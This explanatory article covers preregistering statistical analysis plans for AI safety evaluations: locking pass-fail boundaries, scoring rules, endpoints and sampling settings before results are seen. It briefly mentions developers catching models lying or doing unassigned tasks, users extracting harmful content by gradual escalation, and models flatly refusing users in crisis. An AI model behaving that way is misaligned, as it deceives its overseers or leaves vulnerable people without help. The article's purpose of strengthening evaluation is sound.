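# Statistical analysis plans for AI safety evaluations: fixing the pass-fail boundary in advance and deciding when to retest

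## What a statistical analysis plan fixes, and why before the results

In a statistical analysis plan, evaluators write down, before they see any results, what they will measure, how they will analyse the measurements and which result counts as a pass. The practice comes from clinical trials of drugs. In AI, it applies to safety evaluations, which developers and outside bodies use to test whether a system does harmful things or could help someone else do them.

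Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a typical safety evaluation of a chat model. Evaluators send the model prompts that ask for harmful instructions, misleading information or abusive content, then check whether it refuses, offers a safe alternative or writes something that could help cause harm. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do much of this testing themselves. Academics, government agencies and third-party evaluators also test models. There are a few dozen third-party organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

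Developers use the results to make major decisions. A developer that finds its model very capable at hacking or biology may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. One that catches the model lying, or doing things nobody assigned to it, may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. There are often several rounds of testing and fixing before the decision, and time is short. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, said it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. If a team in that position has not set its rules beforehand, it will set them after seeing the results.

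### One assistant and a thousand prompts

Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant, and its evaluators have agreed that the assistant passes if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its harmful-response rate is below 1%. They draw 1,000 prompts independently, collect one response to each, and label each response harmful or harmless.

The endpoint is the measurement the verdict is based on, here the share of the 1,000 prompts that get a harmful response. It estimates the true rate, which is the share that would get a harmful response if the evaluators could keep drawing prompts of the same kind forever. Another 1,000 prompts would give a somewhat different count from the same assistant, so the observed share alone cannot show whether the true rate is below 1%, as a pass requires.

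A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. The procedure behind a 95% interval captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. When only one direction matters, as with harm, evaluators can put the whole 5% of error on that side and use just the upper end, which is the confidence limit in the rule. The exact binomial method sets this limit at the rate where a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of only 5%. For 1,000 prompts it gives these results:

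| Harmful responses | Observed rate | Upper 95% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.30% | pass |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% | pass |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | fail |
| 9 | 0.9% | 1.57% | fail |

The assistant passes only if it gives at most 4 harmful responses. Nine would fail it, although a reader who compared only the observed rate of 0.9% with the boundary would pass it. An assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would produce nine or fewer in about 7% of evaluations, too often for the evaluators to rule that rate out.

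### Presumed unsafe

A null hypothesis is the claim that evaluators keep unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. From here on, the system is presumed unsafe, so the null hypothesis in the running example is that the true rate is 1% or higher. The assistant passes if the evaluators reject this claim and fails otherwise, so a fail may mean that the assistant is dangerous or that the test was too small to tell.

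The opposite presumption is more lenient, though it may sound just as neutral. If the evaluators presumed the assistant safe, and failed it only on statistically significant evidence of a harmful-response rate above 1%, it could give 15 harmful responses in 1,000 and still pass. In a test of 50 prompts it could pass with two, an observed rate of 4%. The smaller test would be easier to pass, so a developer in a hurry would have good reason to run it. If the evaluators presumed the assistant unsafe, it could not pass a 50-prompt test, because even zero harmful responses would leave the upper limit on the rate near 5.8%.

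The evaluators can still make two kinds of error: a false pass, when they pass a system whose true rate is at or beyond the boundary, and a false fail, when they refuse to pass one whose true rate is acceptable. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors respectively, a Type I error being the wrongful rejection of the null hypothesis. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% passes the 1,000-prompt test about 2.9% of the time, which is within the permitted 5%. The rule cannot hit 5% exactly because counts are whole numbers.

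Power is the probability of a pass when the true rate equals the planning rate, the rate the evaluators assumed when they calculated the sample size. With a planning rate of 0.3%, the 1,000-prompt test has a power of about 82%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half of what the boundary allows, would pass only 44% of the time. The company may find that intolerable, and it should find this out before the test.

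### Four harmful responses or nine

Suppose the evaluators ran the test without first writing down what counts as "harmful". Four of the 1,000 responses give complete, usable instructions for something dangerous. Five more begin with a refusal but then reveal part of the method. If only complete answers count as harmful, the count is 4, the upper limit is about 0.9%, and the assistant passes. If any response with dangerous content counts, the count is 9, the upper limit is about 1.6%, and the assistant fails. Both rules are defensible. Only the scoring rule differs, so anyone who chooses it after seeing both counts is also deciding whether the assistant passes.

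This can happen without anyone cheating. After looking at the five borderline responses, the evaluators may sincerely decide that a half-refusal is not really a harm, but they would have felt no need to consider the question if the assistant had passed under the strict rule. The 5% cap on false passes holds only if the evaluators would use the same rule whatever the results. Suppose an assistant has a true rate of 2% under the strict rule and 0.3% under the lenient one. Evaluators who keep to the strict rule would pass it less than once in 10,000 evaluations, while those who switch to the lenient rule whenever it fails the strict one would pass it about 82% of the time.

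In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that AI evaluators preregister their plans. They point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to make their systems look good, and can do so by choosing the most flattering analysis or metric. They compare this to medicine, where a similar incentive led drug developers to bury or play down evidence of side effects.

### What clinical trials worked out

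In 1998 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines, issued E9, a guideline on clinical trial statistics for Europe, Japan and the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration published the American edition as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). Under E9, the company behind a trial sets out the main features of the analysis in the trial protocol before the trial begins, and may put the technical detail in a separate statistical analysis plan. It has to finish that plan before anyone learns which patients received the drug ("breaks the blind"), and it keeps formal records of when the plan was finished and when the blind was broken. Auditors later use the plan to check whether the statisticians did what they had said they would, as EUPATI's *Statistical Analysis Plan*,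 a teaching page for patients, explains.

E9 says that naming "mortality" as the endpoint is inadequate, because a statistician can compare either the proportions alive at a fixed date or the whole distribution of survival times. "Harmful-response rate" is at least as vague. E9 also asks for criteria to be set in advance wherever a trial turns a graded measurement into a yes or no, such as counting a diastolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg as a success, because knowing the results could easily bias the choice. A harm label is the same kind of yes-or-no judgment. FDA's text of E9 says that changing the endpoint after the blind is broken is almost always unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

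E9 also supports presuming a system unsafe. For trials meant to show that a new drug is equivalent to an old one, or at least no worse, E9 states that it is inappropriate to infer equivalence from a failure to find a significant difference. It also warns that many flaws in the design or conduct of such trials push the result towards the conclusion the sponsor wants. AI safety evaluations have the same problem, because prompts that are too easy, or a judge that overlooks harm, lower the count of harmful responses. Presuming the system unsafe helps prevent it from passing merely because the sample was small, but doesn't correct for these flaws.

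E9 gives the conventional error rates as 5% or less for Type I error and 10% to 20% for Type II error, which corresponds to 80% to 90% power. For one-sided tests in regulatory settings, it describes half the usual Type I error as preferable, so 2.5% where a two-sided test would use 5%. The running example uses the full 5%. At 2.5%, the upper limit for 4 harmful responses in 1,000 rises to about 1.02%, and the assistant fails. Because this choice can change the result, the plan should specify the confidence level as well as the scoring rule.

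Readers of E9 will find the error labels reversed. E9 states that in safety analyses the Type II error is usually the greater concern. This refers to tests whose null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference, so a Type II error means missing a harm. When evaluators instead presume the system unsafe, missing a harm is a Type I error, the false pass.

The analogy with drug trials is imperfect because trial statisticians can look through the pooled data for missing values and oddities, and amend the plan, while they still do not know which treatment did better. The running example has only one assistant and one count, so anyone who has read the harm labels has seen the result. Before labelling starts, evaluators can check that all 1,000 responses arrived, but they also have to settle the scoring rule by then.

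A deeper gap is that ICH wrote E9 mainly with efficacy in mind. E9 acknowledges that the range of possible adverse effects is very large, that unforeseeable ones are always possible, and that confirmatory trials (those that test a hypothesis stated in advance) rarely provide conclusive information on safety. An AI evaluation plan built on one harm rate likewise covers only the harms that people anticipated.

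E9 leaves room for surprises alongside a fixed plan by separating confirmatory from exploratory work. In exploratory work, investigators may let the data suggest the hypothesis, and the result can add to the evidence but cannot serve as formal proof. FDA's text also asks sponsors to report every sign of toxicity they find while exploring the data. Similarly, a tester who stumbles on a new way around the assistant's safeguards should report it. The company may hold back the release because of that finding, whatever the plan contains, but it cannot use an unplanned analysis to turn a fail into a pass.

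### Stating exactly what the evaluators want to estimate

Twenty years of experience with trial plans showed that a trial could follow its plan faithfully and still leave readers unsure which question it had answered. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) addresses this with the estimand, a precise description of what the trial is to estimate. FDA published the addendum in the United States as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). An estimand specifies the treatment, the population, the variable measured on each patient, and the summary across patients, such as a mean or a proportion. It also covers "intercurrent events", which occur after treatment starts and change what a measurement means, such as a patient taking an additional medicine.

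Most of this translates easily. The treatment becomes a particular version of the assistant with its settings, the population becomes the kind of prompts the evaluators want to draw a conclusion about, the variable is the harm label, and the summary is the proportion of harmful responses. Intercurrent events take more thought. Suppose a separate filter blocks some of the assistant's responses before the user sees them. The evaluators can score what reached the user, which resembles what ICH calls the treatment policy strategy. Or they can score what the user would have seen without the filter, which resembles a hypothetical strategy. The first score measures the safety of the product, and the second measures the safety of the underlying model. If the company later sells access to the model without the filter, only the second score is useful to the buyer.

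ICH distinguishes such events from missing data, and the difference can decide the verdict. Suppose a server error leaves one prompt without a response, and 4 of the other 999 responses are harmful. If the evaluators drop the missing response, the upper limit stays near 0.91% and the assistant passes. If they count it as harmful, the total is 5 and the assistant fails. Either treatment is reasonable if they chose it beforehand.

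The addendum also sets the order of planning. Planners start from the objective, derive the estimand from it, and only then select a method of analysis, which they specify in enough detail for a third party to replicate exactly. They should not let the available data or a favourite method determine the question. AI evaluators who already have a set of prompts and an automatic judge are tempted to do this by defining harm as whatever the judge flags.

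### The parts of a plan, in order

For an AI safety evaluation the same logic gives the following order, in which most decisions depend on the ones above them.

1. The decision and the claim. The evaluators name the version of the system, the users and prompts to which the claim applies, and what the company will do after a pass or a fail.
2. The endpoint. They write the scoring rule, say what to do with blocked or missing responses, and define the trial unit, meaning what counts as one observation (a prompt, a response, a conversation or a whole attack campaign).
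3. The operating point, which is the set of system settings and score cut-offs at which they will run the test. A count of harmful responses means little without the cut-off at which the judge flags a response.
4. The boundary and the confidence limit. They give the boundary, the confidence level and the method of calculation, in the running example 1%, one-sided 95% and exact binomial.
5. The sample size. They calculate it from the planning rate and the power they want, and they cannot do so without the boundary and the limit.
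6. The rules for several endpoints, early looks at the data and repeated attempts. An unsafe system gets extra chances to pass if the evaluators may declare a pass at an early look, if the company may try again after a fail, or if a pass on any one of several endpoints is enough. A stricter confidence level can make up for that, at the price of a larger sample. If the system has to pass on every endpoint, the confidence level can stay as it is, but an acceptable system then has more ways to fail, and keeping up the power also takes a larger sample. The evaluators therefore usually have to return to the fifth step once.
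7. The drift alarm and the retest. They state which monitoring data after deployment would end the pass, and what a new evaluation would then involve.

Once all of this is written down, the evaluators lock the plan by time-stamping it, so that any later change is visible. They send the assistant its first prompt only after the plan is locked.

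## Writing and locking the plan

Evaluators of a language model need several pages to specify what they are testing, whereas a trial team can identify a drug and its dose in one line. The count of harmful responses depends on the model's system prompt, the randomness of its output, the software that sends the prompts and the judge that labels the responses. If the evaluators leave any of these open, they can choose it after seeing the count.

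### What goes into the file

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for behavioural experiments on language models. Preregistration means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Most of the template carries over to a safety test, and for the running example the evaluators might fill it in like this:

| Entry | What the evaluators write |
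|---|---|
| System | Build number of the assistant and the dates of access |
| Prompts | Full text of the assistant's hidden instructions and of all 1,000 test prompts |
| Sampling | Temperature 1 (the setting for randomness), one response per prompt, at most 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Test software | Name and version |
| Judge | Model version, full text of the judge prompt, and a rule for responses that the judge will not label |
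| Retries | Up to two after a server error, none after a complete response |
| Refusals | Harmless, unless the response goes on to give dangerous content |
| Exclusions and broken runs | No exclusions; a response still missing after the retries counts as harmful |
| Pilot history | Three versions of the judge prompt, tried on 200 other prompts |
| Decision rule | Pass if the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is below 1% |

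Providers may change how a model behaves without renaming it, so Vaccaro asks for the exact version and the access date. If the model can be downloaded, the plan should identify the exact file and any compression of it. The plan should also specify the test software. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on the same benchmark, and after a long investigation they traced the conflict to different test software. The plan should also state the limit on response length, because a limit of 200 tokens could cut off dangerous instructions before they become usable.

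Retries can change the verdict. Suppose 3% of prompts draw a harmful response half the time and the rest never do, so the true rate is 1.5%. If an evaluator reruns each prompt that drew a harmful response, to rule out a fluke, and counts only those that draw one again, the measured rate will be about 0.75%. That moves the assistant from above the boundary to below it.

A language-model judge can cause the same problem, because it may refuse to label the most dangerous responses. Suppose it flags three responses as harmful and refuses to label three others, which all turn out to contain dangerous instructions. If the evaluators drop the three unlabeled responses, the upper limit is about 0.78% and the assistant passes. If they count them as harmful, the limit is about 1.18% and it fails.

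The plan includes the pilot history because piloting is legitimate but can bias the result. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher tests fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one. The researcher may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen because the registered version may be the one that happened to give the expected result. Similarly, a developer who tries fifteen sets of hidden instructions on the test prompts has in effect taken the test fifteen times.

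Official guidance covers only part of this list. NAAIMES (2026), the international network that grew out of the AI safety institutes, published a guide to automated evaluations in July. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises the guide, which advises evaluators to design a repeatable process and record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods they used. Evaluators can follow this advice and still choose the settings late, because they can make the record after the test. The guide does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses, so evaluators of the chat assistant have to write the decision rule without it.

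### How far free choices can move a finding

To show how much results depend on such choices, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model family, the hidden instructions, how far the anchor was from a sensible answer, how the model received the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could even pick three models from different families that agreed and present their agreement as a check on the result.

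Some of that spread is probably real, because different models may well anchor differently and changing the question changes the experiment somewhat. The 2,430 results therefore don't all measure the same quantity. But a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell whether the researcher chose it before or after seeing the rest. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas another round of human participants costs enough to discourage researchers from trying many versions.

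Vaccaro cites a large 2015 replication project in psychology in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration curbing selective analysis, although researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't.

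*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) brought the method to AI safety with a preregistered study of six leading models. A scaffold is software that wraps a model for practical use, for example by splitting a task into parts or calling the model several times. The study tested whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold inside a scaffold. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras fixed an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in advance, so a scaffold would count as practically harmless only if the data ruled out a larger effect.

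Two of the scaffolds met that standard. ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and action, and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the pooled share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The map-reduce scaffold, which divides a question among several workers and then merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or roughly one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

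The scoring method also affected the results. Gringras used a language model to judge open-ended answers. A simpler method, which searches responses for typical refusal phrases, would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the safety score rose by 4.8 points on the bias questions and 19.6 on the sycophancy questions, both well above the one-point boundary in the running example. The two formats also need different scoring, so these differences reflect the whole procedure and do not mean that the models became safer.

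A locked plan would have prevented Gringras from choosing a scoring method based on its results, but it would not have removed every source of bias. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main tool for building the test software and one of the six models tested. Gringras discloses this, reports that the map-reduce result holds when Opus is excluded, and asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using another model.

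### Locking the file

The simplest way to lock a plan is to upload it to a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, where Gringras registered the scaffold study. The registry dates the upload and keeps the original. Researchers can keep the document hidden until they choose to release it. This suits safety evaluators because a developer who read the test prompts could train the model on them.

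Evaluators who don't want to hand over the plan can use a cryptographic hash, a short string (64 characters with the common SHA-256 method) that a program computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same string, but changing "1%" to "2%" anywhere in the plan gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that gives the same string as the first. The evaluators send only the string to an independent time-stamping service, which signs it together with the date. After the test they publish the plan, and anyone can compute its string and compare it with the signed one to check that the plan hasn't changed since that date.

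A developer seeking money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, has built a tool called PRML for locking AI evaluation plans. Before the run, the user writes nine fields, including the metric, dataset and threshold, into a file. The tool hashes the file, obtains a time stamp and can add the hash to a public log. The developer claims only that this proves "the bar was locked first", not that the result is correct.

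A time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not that the test came later. A company could run the test in private, write a plan that fits the result, lock it and then announce the run. The tool's developer says its main technical gap is that nothing links the locked file to evidence from the run. A company could also lock one plan with a boundary of 1% and another with 2%, then publish whichever suits it. An outside party can prevent both by supplying new test prompts only after it has received a single plan.

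Public review also helps because, as Carro and colleagues point out, reviewers who see a plan before the test may ask for changes that a team cannot easily make if it has secretly finished its study. This only catches such a team if the changes affect how it collects its data, since it could still clarify the plan's wording.

### Recording a change

Evaluators sometimes have to change a plan after locking it. For example, a provider may withdraw the version under test after 600 prompts, or a batch of prompts may turn out to contain duplicates. The evaluators then keep the original plan and add an entry with the old rule, the new rule, the date, the reason and which results they had seen by then. If both rules can still be applied, the evaluators should also report the verdict under each.

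Gringras had to make a large change of this kind. The items registered as a sycophancy test only measured whether models could recall facts, which is not a safety property. Gringras added a real sycophancy benchmark in a dated addendum to the registration and kept the original items as a control, to show how the scaffolds affect a task with no safety content. Readers can therefore see both the mistake and the correction. However, the new benchmark can have the same standing as the original plan only if the addendum came before the results that bear on that benchmark.

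*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its deviations from the plan in a separate section, where they are easy to find. According to its methods section, the plan was time-stamped before the preprint was released. Readers also need to know whether the time stamp came before the first look at the data, because otherwise the results could have shaped the plan.

The developer on Manifund changed a decision rule after publishing it. Under the original terms on the funding page, the developer would stop seeking money for the tool unless outside software projects adopted it by 1 December 2026. A dated correction moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and allowed a paid contract, or a customer that requires the tool, to count as well. Both changes make the test easier to meet, which readers can see because the developer left the old terms on the page.

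A registered study can also change its headline finding without changing its plan. Gringras estimated how reliably a safety score combining the four benchmarks would rank the models, using a measure, G, that runs from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect reliability). On the early project page for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a G of 0.000 and said that safety rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks. In the October 2026 paper, the estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

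The new interval includes the old figure of zero, so the later analysis does not refute it. But the early page gave that figure without an interval, which made it read as proof that a combined score is worthless. The paper shows only that the data are compatible with both a nearly useless score and a very good one, which is reason enough not to base a release on the score. The map-reduce effect was 7.3 points in both versions. That effect was estimated from tens of thousands of answers, while G has to be estimated from six models and four benchmarks. If the plan requires an interval with every headline figure, evaluators will be less tempted to base a strong claim on a single number.

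### PREP-Eval, step by step

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers planning, registration and reporting deviations in six phases. In the first, the evaluators of the chat assistant would write down why they are testing it, what they will measure, and what time, money and access they have. Carro and colleagues separate the purpose from the measurement because many teams choose a metric without stating the decision it should inform. The evaluators then compare possible methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis. They turn this into a project plan, circulate it for comment and, at the end of the third phase, submit it to a time-stamped repository.

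The evaluators then collect data, starting with a pilot. In the fifth phase, they explore the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions. Finally, they draw conclusions, decide on next steps and file a report alongside the original plan, explaining each deviation from it.

One step in this sequence is too loose for a pass-fail verdict, because Carro and colleagues let evaluators look for unexpected patterns at the start of the fifth phase and adjust the analysis plan before they run the planned analysis. Disclosing the change may be enough in a research paper, where readers can discount the result. But a company about to release a product will act on the verdict, and disclosure doesn't bring the chance of a false pass back down to 5%. Evaluators who use PREP-Eval for a release decision should calculate the planned verdict first and look for unexpected patterns afterwards. The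 pilot is less of a problem, provided they run it on prompts they won't use in the test.

There is also little evidence yet on how the protocol works in live use. Carro and colleagues demonstrate it on six cases, but they fitted it to existing studies in five and invented the sixth. They note that earlier proposals recommend preregistration without explaining how to do it. They also note that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

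### How common locked plans are

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) seems to confirm this. The paper gathers public reports on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into a common format, in which the field for a preregistration link was filled for 0.0% of the benchmarks.

The 0.0% figure accurately shows that these records contain no links to preregistered plans, but it doesn't measure how many plans exist. Reuel and colleagues built the records from published material and deliberately left commitments made before a run to other systems, such as preregistration registries, so a team could have registered a plan without the link reaching their database. The only other field they report at 0.0% records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and it stays empty unless a developer volunteers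 that information. The preregistration field may be empty for a similar reason.

The absence of ordinary settings is a better sign of the problem. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the collection, 93.9% have no recorded temperature and 95.6% have no recorded maximum response length. Even with a locked plan, a reader could not check from these records whether the evaluators had followed it on either setting.

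The developer on Manifund checked 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme that asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The developer could recover the decision rule from three, and only one gave an explicit numerical threshold. The developer made this count alone and has a tool to promote, but also published a list of the documents so that others can check the count. One assurance firm replied that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If so, some locked rules exist but aren't public, and a client has to trust the firm about when they were locked.

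### What to do with a surprise

Evaluators can still explore beyond a fixed plan, which addresses the common objection that such plans make them overlook whatever they did not expect. An unplanned finding may block a release, but it cannot turn a fail into a pass.

Requiring an assistant to avoid a blocking discovery as well as pass the planned test cannot raise its chance of passing. The false-pass rate therefore stays under its 5% cap, however widely the evaluators search.

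This can produce many more false fails. Suppose the 1,000 prompts cover 20 topics with 50 prompts each, and the assistant has a true rate of 0.3% in every topic. In about 18% of evaluations, at least one topic will still show two or more harmful responses, an observed rate of at least 4%. Blocking the release whenever this happened would cut this acceptable assistant's chance of passing from about 82% to about 73%. A single response with working bomb-making instructions can justify blocking a release, but a cluster of harmful responses in one topic is weaker evidence. The evaluators should therefore draw fresh prompts on that topic and test them under a new locked plan before concluding that the assistant does worse there.

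Errors whose correction would help the assistant are harder to handle fairly. Suppose the judge flags six responses, and the evaluators find that two of them only warn about a dangerous practice. The corrected count is four, which would pass. But the evaluators have read only the responses that counted against the assistant, so their corrections could only lower the total. They can plan in advance to have people review every flagged response and a random sample of the others, and set a rule for how errors in either direction change the count. Without such a rule, the fail stands, and the company has to repair the judge and test again.

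After the planned comparison found the 7.3-point drop, further work by Gringras suggested that the map-reduce scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options before the workers saw the question. Options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that divides the question, but in at most five inputs at any worker position. The drop may therefore largely reflect a change in the question rather than a less safe model. Gringras could still discover this because having a plan did not rule out work outside it. But if a company's map-reduce product had failed the planned comparison, even a good explanation like this would not be enough to pass it. The company would have to run a new test with the options kept in place. Gringras did try a version of the scaffold that keeps them.

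The objection is stronger when time is short. A team with four business days, as SecureBio had with Astra, may spend all of them on the planned prompts and leave no time to explore. The team can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the testing hours in the plan for open-ended attacks and reporting those results separately from the harm rate.

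## Choosing the endpoint

A locked plan can still contain a bad endpoint. Suppose the company worries that its assistant "helps with self-harm". Evaluators cannot count how often this happens until they decide which conversations to include, what makes up one observation, and which replies amount to help.

### From a worry to a rate

*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests starting with the overall concern, then naming the outcomes associated with it, then finding something to measure for each outcome. If the concern is that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon, one outcome is that the model can provide technically sound protocols for making dangerous agents.

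With self-harm, the concern is that a person in crisis comes to harm after talking to the assistant. The assistant could contribute by explaining a method, by encouraging the person or by offering no route to help, and reviewers can look for all of these in a transcript. The evaluators might then write the endpoint like this:

| Element | What the evaluators write |
|---|---|
| Population of inputs | English-language conversations in which an adult mentions suicide or self-harm, drawn at random from last quarter's de-identified logs |
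| Trial unit | One conversation, in which a second language model takes over the user's part after the opening message |
| Event | At least one reply that explains a method, encourages self-harm or leaves a user in crisis without a route to human help |
| Time window | The assistant's first ten replies |
| Summary measure | Share of conversations with the event |

The population matters most here because it sets the denominator of the harm rate. Suppose one conversation in 500 mentions self-harm, and the evaluators sample from all conversations. An assistant that mishandled every conversation mentioning self-harm, but no others, would have a harm rate of 0.2%. It would pass a test of 1,000 conversations about 95% of the time.

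The number of turns an endpoint covers matters because a model may fail late in a conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from November, warns about long conversations. According to Ryan's account in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. A test that stopped after one reply would miss that failure.

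The event needs the most detail. The plan for the running example scored refusals as harmless, which makes sense when someone asks for bomb-making instructions. A person in crisis is different, and Anthropic calls it a failure when a model simply declines to engage with one. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals while helping nobody. Suppose 1,000 conversations include these:

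| What happens | Conversations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains a method in full | 2 | event |
| The assistant explains part of a method | 2 | event |
| The assistant refuses a user in crisis and offers no route to help | 3 | event |
| The assistant withholds the method, responds with support and gives a crisis line | 60 | no event |
| The assistant times out, and does so again in two reruns | 1 | event |

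If the evaluators counted only full explanations, the upper limit would be about 0.63% and the assistant would pass. Including the partial answers would raise the limit to 0.91%, and the assistant would still pass. Adding the three flat refusals would bring the count to seven and the limit to about 1.31%, so the assistant would fail. Adding the timeout would raise the limit to 1.44%.

The timeout counts as an event because a user who gets no reply is in much the same position as one the assistant refuses to help. For each rerun, the evaluators should restart the conversation from the first message, because repeating only the last reply would give the assistant a second try at the hardest point.

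A model's harm rate can depend heavily on whether partial answers count as harmful, because they can outnumber complete ones. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) sorted responses to harmful prompts into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, complied fully in 5.9% of responses and partially in 10.9%. Its harm rate is therefore 5.9% if evaluators count only full compliance, or 16.8% if they also count partial answers.

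Ryan reports that Anthropic wants subject-matter experts and measurement specialists to design evaluations together. For this endpoint, clinicians would write the rule for what counts as adequate support, and the measurement specialists would decide how to sample and score the conversations.

### Why the trial unit matters

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. Evaluators who collect five responses to each prompt can summarise them in at least three ways. They can take the share of all responses that are harmful, the share of prompts on which most responses are harmful, or the share of prompts with any harmful response in five. Here are three assistants with the same rate per response:

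| Where the harm occurs | Harmful responses | Prompts with a harmful majority in five | Prompts with any harm in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 0.4% of prompts, every time | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| On 2% of prompts, one time in five | 0.40% | 0.12% | 1.34% |
| On every prompt, 0.4% of the time | 0.40% | almost 0% | 1.98% |

The rate per response converts into a number of incidents. At 0.4%, a million responses to prompts of this kind contain about 4,000 harmful ones, whichever of the three assistants wrote them. The rate of any harm in five is the share of prompts that would produce at least one harmful response if the user pressed "try again" four times, and by that measure two of the three assistants are above the 1% boundary. A majority label describes an assistant's typical behaviour but misses almost all of the third assistant's intermittent failures, so it is usually a poor safety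 endpoint.

To measure how unstable responses are, Larsen collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (starting points for the random choices). Depending on the model, responses to the same prompt received different labels for 18% to 28% of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the 20 only 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling across temperatures.

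This is good evidence against using one response to classify a prompt, for example to list the prompts that a model reliably refuses. On average, though, a test with one response per prompt still gives the correct harm rate per response. Some of the mismatches make the model look safer than its majority label and others make it look worse, so they don't imply that the overall harm rate is wrong by 7.5 percentage points. The majority label also sets a low standard. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its most common label is "refuse" even though half of the responses at least partly answered the request.

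Even at temperature 0, labels changed between seeds on 5% to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. The choice of judge also affected how often labels changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed label with a Llama judge, compared with 27.3% with a Claude judge.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapts a test in which engineers heat and shake electronics until weak parts fail. The method repeats each prompt many times at several temperatures and estimates the probability that a response fails. Broadwater reports that models with similar scores on a conventional benchmark can have substantially different failure rates when tested this way. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated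 Prompt Sampling* (2026), a calibration run with 100 responses per prompt gave failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.

In the first paper, Broadwater counts every response as a failure unless the judge labels it safe and coherent, so gibberish and responses that the judge could not classify also count. If the calibration run used the same rule, 5.5% overstates the rate of harm. The companion paper also claims that tests with few responses per prompt substantially underestimate risk. This cannot be true in general for the failure rate per response, because the expected average is the same with one response per prompt as with a hundred. The extra responses show which prompts fail intermittently and how likely a persistent user is to get a harmful answer. They add less precision than the same number of new prompts would, because responses to the same prompt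 tend to be similar.

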